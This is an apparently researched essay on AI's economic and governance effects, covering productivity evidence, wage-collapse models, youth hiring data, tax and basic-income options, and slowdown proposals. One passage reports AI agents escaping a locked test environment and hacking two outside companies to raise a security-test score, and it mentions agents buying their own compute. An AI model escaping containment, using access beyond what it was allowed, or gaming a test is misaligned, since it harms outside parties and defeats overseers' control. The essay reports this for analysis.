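Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside it never does useful work. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American output in 2025 and would add about as much in 2026. Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI makes workers more productive. It grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). AI has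 not yet visibly sped up productivity growth in these figures.

Syverson (2026) considers AI plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer, and notes that earlier ones brought periods of faster productivity growth. But firms first have to redesign their work, train staff and write new software, which takes time and money without producing anything that statisticians count, so productivity can dip before it rises. A disappointing productivity figure in 2026 is therefore consistent with either a boom in 2030 or no boom.

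AI has advanced furthest in software, so software offers an early test of weak links. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared their output. With all the tools together, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and issued only 1.3 times as many releases.

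People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. In four large app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or customers need time to find them.

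This is the most direct evidence for weak links, though it covers one industry over a few years. The study excludes software that firms write for their own use and does not measure quality directly. The bottleneck in reviewing code may also be temporary, because AI is learning to do that task, but customers' attention would be harder to automate.

### Where an explosion would first appear

Total output would be one of the last figures to show explosive growth. Suppose the industries that make chips, robots and power equipment account for 1 per cent of the economy and double their output every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. Total growth would be 3 per cent in the first year, 4 in the second and 6 in the third, all of which a normal boom could produce. It would not pass 30 per cent until the seventh year, although data on those industries would show the doubling from the start.

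Rapid growth in one industry is not enough to show that the whole economy will grow fast. Computing has expanded enormously for fifty years, but its share of the economy has not risen to match, because its price fell nearly as fast. Evidence of that would be very fast growth in physical things that remain expensive, such as robots, power stations and factories, along with a rising share of total spending on them. Electricity generation and factory construction would be especially informative, because an economy of AI workers would need much more of both.

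Real interest rates might rise even earlier, because they depend on what investors expect. A rise of several percentage points in many countries at once, without higher inflation or a government debt crisis to explain it, would suggest that investors had begun to take explosive growth seriously.

Statistics on total output could miss some of the gains. LEAP's experts estimated that the average American chatbot user would have to be paid about $450 a month to give up the tools, and most of that value is not counted in national accounts. But statisticians would probably notice if the number of factories doubled. A year or two of 4 per cent growth would be weak evidence that AI had sped up growth, because the American economy averaged more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1992 to 2001. Several years of growth above 7 per cent, if they did not follow a recession, would exceed the range that economists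 gave even for rapid AI progress.

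## Jobs, wages and the division of income

An economy can grow very fast while most of its workers become poorer. In standard theory, wages can rise for years as machines take over tasks, because people are still needed for the rest, and then fall sharply once machines can do nearly all the work. So far AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get hired, though total employment has held up. These effects are a poor guide to what superintelligence would do to wages.

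### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Suppose an accounting firm buys software that prepares tax returns. The firm then needs fewer hours of accountants' work for the same number of returns. This is displacement, and on its own it lowers pay. But AI can also increase demand for labour by making workers more productive, as the French Treasury (DG Trésor) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). Returns get cheaper, and customers spend the savings on more accounting or on something else. Some of the new demand is for tasks that did not exist before, such as checking the software's work.

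Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add investment to this account. They divide all work into very small tasks, which differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to some level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. While machines are plentiful enough that nobody has to do a task a machine could do,

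output = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

where m is the share of tasks that machines can do and, as before, K stands for machines, L for workers and A for technology. The wage is what one extra worker adds to output. Once so many tasks are open to machines that some people have to compete with them, output becomes A × (K + L) and the wage falls to A, which is what a worker could produce with no machines at all.

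Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receiving 66 per cent of income. Their formulas give the following results, with machines, output and wages each starting at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Stock of machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 per cent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 100 | 131 | 44 | 22 per cent |
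| 80 per cent | 200 | 214 | 119 | 37 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 | 131 | 36 | 18 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 200 | 239 | 36 | 10 per cent |

If automation spreads to 80 per cent of tasks and nobody builds more machines, displaced workers crowd into the remaining fifth and the wage falls by more than half. Doubling the stock of machines makes people's work scarce again, and the wage rises above its starting level. At 100 per cent, extra machines still raise output but don't raise the wage, because a machine can replace a worker at every task.

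Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If some tasks always remain for people, that depends on the share of those tasks that machines take over each year. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative values, wages grow by about 2 per cent a year in the long run if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth peaks at 18 per cent when machines take over 9 per cent, and falls to 6 per cent when they take over 15 per cent. If they take over more than 18 per cent, wages collapse and stay flat. Other values would change these thresholds, but faster automation would still help workers up to a point and then hurt them.

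If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines can eventually do all of them. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do the last task. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst in which AI takes over a large block of tasks, such as most office work, and then slows down. Wages collapse about as early as in the five-year case but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Superintelligence without capable robots might have a similar effect, unless such robots arrived before wages recovered.

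### How the price of computing would limit pay

Once AI can do a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost. Suppose an AI needs ten hours on one chip to do what an accountant does in an hour, and the chip rents for $3 an hour. The accountant can earn at most $30 an hour. If better software cuts the work to five hours on the chip, the limit falls to $15, or to $10 if the rent also falls to $2. Strong demand for AI elsewhere would help the accountant by raising chip rents. A rent of $6 instead of $3 would double the limit.

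In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. Wages would not fall to zero, because computing power would still be scarce and a person who does a job frees some of it for another use. But pay would be tied to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, so it could no longer rise with the rest of the economy.

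Comparative advantage, which some people hope will protect workers, implies that they can find something to sell but doesn't guarantee that the price will cover food and rent. The principle, from David Ricardo, is that a country worse at producing everything can still gain from trade by concentrating on what it is least bad at. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses the idea through a comparison with ants, which might still have something useful to exchange with people. Even a superintelligence would have limited computing power and better uses for some of it than replacing workers, but the rental price of a chip already reflects those uses. If $10 of computing can replace an hour of an accountant's work, nobody will pay more than $10 for that hour.

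People would not necessarily keep essential jobs to themselves either. Restrepo points out that an essential job done only by people would hold back an economy in which everything else was expanding, so the owners of computing power would use some of it to do that job. They might not automate less essential work, and Restrepo's examples include hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics. People would continue to do such work because their wages would be lower than the cost of automating it.

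Workers' share of income would shrink even if their pay held steady. For example, if all workers together could do as much work as the world's computers, they would receive half of all income. If computing power then grew to 99 times that level, they would receive 1 per cent.

Even if AI systems could do every job in 2028, a shortage of chips could delay the replacement of human workers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2027 is 33 million to 171 million agents. Running around the clock at human speed, they would do the work of about 140 million to 720 million people on a 40-hour week, compared with a world workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. Agents often work much faster than people, so the true figure could be far higher.

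Restrepo expects a smoother transition if computing power, rather than software, is the main limit. AI would take over the tasks that need the least computing first, and workers would gradually move to others. If computing were plentiful and software were the limit, each breakthrough could cut an occupation's pay very quickly, while people whose tasks AI could not yet do would earn large but temporary premiums. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips might change work gradually overall but suddenly in occupations that take little computing to automate, such as translation.

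### Jobs people want a human to do

Societies may keep people in certain jobs even when machines could do them better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour could remain scarce and wages could keep growing after full automation became technically possible.

Workers' pay would depend heavily on how rich everyone else becomes. Suppose workers now receive half of national income, and people later spend 10 per cent of their income on services that only a human may provide, while other work pays almost nothing. Total pay would return to its present level only if output rose fivefold. If output doubled, workers together would earn 60 per cent less than today. Pay might also be divided unevenly, with most spending on live performers, for example, going to a few famous ones.

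People's preference for human workers may weaken as machines improve. A society might find it hard to defend biased human judges if AI judges were plainly fairer. Korinek and Suh note that a robot priest might one day be hard to tell from a human one. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a sick child far better medical care because it lacked "the human touch", and probably few would. Jobs in which people value human participation for its own sake, such as competing in sport, look safer than those in which people want a human mainly because they trust one more.

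### The case for labour staying scarce and well paid

Many economists doubt that machines will ever run out of difficult tasks to learn. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise indefinitely if enough hard tasks always remain. Strong bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, would have a similar effect because the people who did the last essential tasks would be very valuable. Even if average pay rose, it could be very unequal. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model with unequal skills, a shrinking group of workers who can do the hardest tasks earns ever more, while everyone else competes with machines.

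DG Trésor points out that after earlier technological revolutions, new jobs made up for the ones that disappeared, which also supports the optimists. But Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old, very small tasks. Writing instructions for an AI, for instance, requires a person to define a goal, draft a text, read the answer and judge it. A machine that could already do each of those tasks could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

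Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher after AGI than before it. Any group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before, so competitive employers would have to pay them at least that much. This is compatible with the fall from 100 to 36 in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's initial economy has no computers or other capital, so all income is wages. Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that raise their pay to 2.8 times what they could earn unaided, and they then lose that advantage.

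In practice, workers who withdrew would need land, buildings, machines and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful. When they assume that a fixed resource such as minerals earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and people are competing with machines after 25 years, even though automation is no faster than in the recent past.

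Better technology could restore wages after a collapse. If automated research raised A by 10 per cent a year, a wage of 36 would return to 100 in about eleven years, or in about four at 30 per cent a year. This requires new technology to make unaided people more productive as well as machines, and it is far from certain that it would. The case for well-paid labour is therefore strong as long as AI leaves a sizeable part of essential work to people, but much weaker if cheap superintelligence is combined with capable robots.

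### What the employment data show

The best-known American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

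Older workers show no such gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, without dismissing more of them, and base pay has not adjusted. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

Google economists blamed the gap on interest rates when the study first appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates probably played some part, but the gap kept widening long after they peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. Other objections are stronger. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

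The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern in administrative records for more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers*. The gap was 20.8 percentage points for this age group and 3.8 for people over 50. Hiring of young software developers and engineers fell by 42 per cent.

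Employment does not necessarily fall when firms hire fewer people, because fewer may leave. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that departures of young permanent staff from the most exposed occupations also fell, by 23 per cent. The researchers surveyed about 6,000 firms. The nearly 600 that used AI intensively had hired fewer young people than the others, but their total employment had not fallen significantly more. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, years after the hiring gap opened, so it cannot show whether the AI use or the gap came first.

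In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study of labour force survey data from 2006 to August 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs that AI might replace. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs it might replace. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people had more difficulty getting work in highly exposed occupations.

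The differences may arise partly because the samples differ. Statistics Canada's age group includes many students with part-time jobs, whereas the American sample includes only full-time employees and over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. AI is a plausible cause of weaker hiring of young office workers in the United States and France, but probably not the only one.

Firms' expectations about employment are mixed. In a euro-area survey reported by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, though this may be because expanding companies are more willing to buy AI. Among about 7,000 French firms that Genre and Parpais describe, managers expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

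### The share of income paid to workers

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The year is on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Their share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970. Since the end of 2000, output per hour has risen 66 per cent, but hourly compensation has risen only 25 per cent after inflation. Different inflation measures explain some of the gap.

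Most of this fall in the labour share came before generative AI, and economists attribute it to cheaper computers, imports, dominant companies and weaker unions. Much of the recent fall reflects higher profits, which reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. AI adds to profits without replacing any workers when a chip maker such as Nvidia earns enormous profits from a building boom, though those profits could shrink if competitors appeared. Theory predicts that heavy automation would lower the labour share, but because the share can fall for these other reasons, its decline is weak evidence that heavy automation has begun.

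The employment studies and labour share data all reflect AI that still needs people for most jobs. A young person who cannot become a programmer can look for other work, and experienced staff can become more valuable by supervising AI. Superintelligence would remove both options. Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise and then collapse. A more worrying sign would be pay for experienced people falling in many occupations at once, to near the cost of the computing that could replace them.

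### Taxes, public ownership, basic income and retraining

A tax system that relies on wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Suppose half of national income is wages, taxed at 30 per cent, and half is capital income, taxed at 15 per cent. The government collects 22.5 per cent of national income. If the wage share falls to 20 per cent, it collects only 18 per cent. It could restore its revenue by raising the tax on capital income to about 21 per cent, but paying benefits to millions of displaced workers would require much more revenue. If the economy doubled in size at the same time, revenue would rise by 60 per cent even at the old rates, so the danger would be greatest if wages fell before the economy grew.

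**Taxes on capital or computing.** A government could change these taxes within a year or two. That is fast enough if automation takes a decade, but perhaps not if a collapse comes within three years. A tax on profits might raise little from AI developers at first. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so more of the early revenue would have to come from their suppliers and customers. Companies making losses would find it harder to avoid a tax on computing power, which also raises the limit on wages. If a 20 per cent tax added 60 cents to the $3 chip, the accountant could earn up to $36 an hour instead of $30.

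The same tax would discourage people from building data centres or encourage them to build abroad. Taxing land and minerals would avoid part of this problem, because a tax does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Suh calculate that if a government slowed automation to the rate that raises wages fastest, workers' pay would grow instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost all of what it could have produced.

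**Public ownership stakes.** Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. A government could also buy shares in many companies through a national fund. If the fund owned a tenth of all capital in the example above, it would receive 5 per cent of national income today. If the economy doubled and capital's share rose to 80 per cent, the fund's income would more than triple without any new law. A fund could work even if change were very fast, but only if it already existed. Buying the shares after investors expected superintelligence would cost far more. The state would also own part of companies it had to regulate.

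A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help people whether their jobs had gone for six years or for ever, and nobody would have to judge who had lost work to AI. Paying each person a fifth of average income costs a fifth of national income, nearly all the revenue in the example. If output tripled, a payment of the same amount would cost less than 7 per cent of national income. A basic income is therefore easiest to afford after a growth explosion and hardest when many people lose their jobs in a short time without one. In that case, a temporary payment to people who had lost their jobs would cost less and could last until wages recovered. Neither payment would restore people's sense that others need their work, a loss Restrepo also takes seriously.

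**Retraining** suits slow automation, in which new work appears and lasts for decades. If wages collapse after three years, a worker who starts a three-year course will qualify just as the new job stops paying. Retraining also does little about the drop in hiring of beginners visible in 2026. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* warns that savings on junior posts will lead to a shortage of experienced staff. Subsidies for first jobs would address the drop in hiring more directly, as long as firms still need experienced people in ten years.

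Since nobody knows which speed to expect, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) stresses that policy has to be adaptable. A parliament could, for example, pass a law now that would automatically raise support payments and capital taxes if the wage share fell below a set level. The law would cost little unless the share fell that far, in which case it would save months of argument.

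### Countries that own little of the AI industry

A country without AI companies can still gain from using AI. Suppose its firms replace work that cost $20 billion a year in wages with AI services from abroad that cost $5 billion. The firms and their customers save $15 billion. If those wages were taxed at 30 per cent, the government loses $6 billion and would have to collect 40 per cent of the savings to replace it. The displaced workers lose the other $14 billion unless they find new jobs.

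If a foreign supplier with no serious competitors charged $18 billion for the same service, the country would save only $2 billion, less than the tax it lost. Competition between AI companies therefore matters more to such countries than to the United States, where some of the supplier's profit would go to American shareholders and tax authorities. Open-weight models would help keep prices down, but many countries would still have to rent chips from abroad to run them.

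The gap between countries may widen even if no policy is meant to widen it. In the euro-area survey, countries whose firms had invested more in AI also planned to invest more in future, with a correlation of 55 per cent. Some of LEAP's experts described a further danger for poorer countries, that robots would draw manufacturing back to rich ones. A basic income in the United States would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American AI model.

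Governments outside the main AI countries can tax AI services where customers use them, as many already do with foreign digital services through sales taxes, so the revenue does not depend on where the supplier books its profit. They can also buy shares in foreign AI and chip companies, as Norway's oil fund does. But a poor country has little money to invest, and a tax on imported AI makes it more expensive for local firms that need it to compete. Replacing the lost wages would then require transfers between countries far larger than any existing aid system provides.

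## What rapid gains would ask of governments and other institutions

Redistribution needs a parliament to pass the law and officials to carry it out, and rapid gains in AI would not necessarily make either work faster. Governments could also have to adjust to new weapons and newly powerful companies, perhaps in a tenth of the time earlier generations had.

### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technical progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's, so the combined effort would grow much faster once AI was doing about as much as people.

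"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what rapid gains would mean for decisions by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 fitting into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

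The danger comes from technology speeding up while people think and negotiate no faster than before. If people also became ten times faster, the same events would just take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The history of nuclear arms control suggests how far diplomacy could fall behind faster technology. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945 but did not sign SALT I, its first agreement with the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles, until May 1972. If weapons technology had moved ten times as fast, the Soviet bomb would have followed Hiroshima by five months, the hydrogen bomb by nine and the intercontinental missile by fourteen. The SALT talks alone took two and a half years, long enough at that pace for 25 years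 of weapons development. Talks that began when only the United States had the bomb would have ended when it was fitting several warheads to each missile.

Even at the real pace of change, SALT I soon fell behind the technology. It limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries could add thousands of warheads without breaking it. But governments can move quickly when frightened. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators in Moscow took under two weeks to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests, though they built on years of earlier talks.

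The slow adoption that Kapoor and colleagues expect would give governments longer to respond to new medicines or factories, but it would help less with software.

### The main pressures

Developers now control a model by correcting it when people notice it behaving badly. They lose that control if its work becomes too complex for people to check, or if it behaves well only while it is being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

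The damage was small, and a sceptic can fairly call the incident a failure of containment, which engineers know how to improve. That argument is convincing as long as people can find misbehaving agents and switch them off, but it is weaker for the agents that OpenAI's Dean Ball has described, which would earn money and buy their own computing power. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer".

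**Concentration of power.** Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. A ruler with automated forces and a bureaucracy of loyal AI systems would not need those people's cooperation. A government that got its income from data centres would also have less reason to keep its workers healthy, educated or content.

A small economic lead could become overwhelming if growth kept accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a country whose output at time t is e^(t²) and a second country that is one period ahead on the same path. The leader's output is e^(2t+1) times the follower's, or about 20 times at t = 1 and 148 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at about 2.7.

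Competition is the main reason to doubt that one company could pull so far ahead. According to Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead of a few months is no great danger if growth stays roughly exponential, but the formula shows why it might be dangerous if advances in AI research speed up further research. In either case, there is little protection against a head of government who takes control of automated forces at home, since that requires no lead over anyone.

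**New weapons.** Faster research could produce engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. At the dimensions they give, eight billion drones would fill 256,000 of the hangar's 260,000 cubic metres. But somebody would also have to manufacture, power and guide the drones, and factories take longer to build than software. Pathogens require much less industry, so the time needed to build factories is less reassuring about them. The best reason for reassurance about pathogens is that technology also helps defenders, who could track new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and install ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air.

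**Rivalry.** A nuclear power that expected a rival to build an effective missile defence might attack first, while its own missiles could still get through. AI companies face a milder version of this problem. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to The Decoder, their statement asks for the ability to slow down but does not call for a pause.

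President Trump sees the contest with China as having a single winner. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions set the pace, being a few months ahead would bring little advantage, and a government would lose little by waiting for safety tests. The race is therefore most dangerous if both sides believe in an intelligence explosion, whether or not one is possible.

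**Disputes over what to believe.** AI can produce persuasive arguments for false claims, tailored to each reader, at very little cost. People might believe them, or stop listening to any argument, including good advice in a crisis. Two experiments give some reason for calm. One found that each tenfold increase in a model's size adds the same modest amount to its persuasiveness. In the other, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, but they worry that officials might ignore sound advice because they have learned to distrust machines or dislike what they hear.

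### What can wait for AI's help

If superintelligence does what people want, it could help with many of these problems, so some work is better left until it exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two main reasons to act earlier on a problem. The problem may arise before superintelligence can help, or the chance to solve it may have passed by then.

| Preparation | Can it wait? | Why |
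|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Often | AI would soon overtake the early work |
| Rules for very advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | It would probably arrive late, when better advice is available |
| Limits on who can command automated forces | No | Somebody could seize power with weaker AI and then control its successors |
| Agreements to share power and wealth | No | A country that has already won has little reason to share |
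| Choosing and training leaders | No | Terms of office and training last for years |
| Letting officials use advanced AI | No | Procurement and privacy rules could block it when it matters most |

The case for early agreements depends on nobody yet knowing who will win. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of controlling all the world's resources, but could instead have a guaranteed fifth of them. If it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2. Once the country has won, sharing would reduce its holdings from all the world's resources to a much smaller share, so it would need some other reason to keep its promise.

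Rules also tend to last. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967 and is effectively unchanged, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think rules now under discussion for space and autonomous weapons could last through an intelligence explosion. They suggest that governments agree in advance on an event that would mark its start, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance in AI may look too small to justify a response.

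### Calls to stop or slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Neither condition depends on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent legal ban on superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. That threshold is about the level of AGI, well below what most forecasters mean by superintelligence, so the ban might forbid systems that would otherwise be useful for decades.

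Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown depended much more on timing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its successors. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. But he argued that spending an extra year or two studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

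Amodei proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that only the first step was within Anthropic's control, and that letting outsiders watch does not in itself slow development. Competitors would need an exemption from antitrust law to agree on limits. Amodei compared a worldwide speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties and considered it barely possible.

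Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Amodei's earlier proposals had drawn the opposite suspicion, that strict rules would protect Anthropic from competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The effect would depend on the rule, because expensive paperwork favours large companies, while a limit on the most capable models would hurt the leading AI companies most.

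Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait about 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

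A compulsory wait would slow an intelligence explosion more than it would slow ordinary progress. A company that develops a new model every six months can keep working with the previous one during the wait and may lose little time. But if automated research cut development to one month, a 90-day wait before each new cycle would stretch the cycle to about four months, allowing three a year instead of twelve. Because each cycle would have a minimum length, the wait would also rule out the growth to infinity that Ord analysed. The weak point is the definition of a new model, since a company could make many small improvements that each fall below the threshold.

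Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a similar delay to investors in October, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. The embedded evaluators could answer this objection if they were free to publish what they found. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the lead is six months, Anthropic would be giving up about a quarter of it.

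The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause under its preferred course, Plan A. If its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, governments have about a year to agree on one. A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If chip makers expanded the world's computing power 2.5-fold during a one-year pause, developers would have much more of it when they resumed. A pause meant to avoid a sudden jump would therefore have to limit chips as well as training. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster progress in algorithms now might even make an eventual intelligence explosion gentler, because there would be less left to discover at once.

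### Limits based on capability

OpenAI's leaders prefer limits that depend on how capable models become. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Passing each threshold would require proof of adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as those safeguards improved. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

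They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each actual next word fragment. A model that always gives the right fragment a 25 per cent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make an agent far more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations as well, which answers part of this criticism, but the companies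 would still have to agree on which ones.

An agreement on capability limits must be in place before AI reaches the first threshold, but it does not require anyone to predict when that will happen. Pachocki, who devised the proposal, thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

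The existing agreement is much looser. On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method. It would improve companies' safety practices however fast AI progresses, but it does not require them to slow down.

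### Proposals in Congress

None of the three major AI proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

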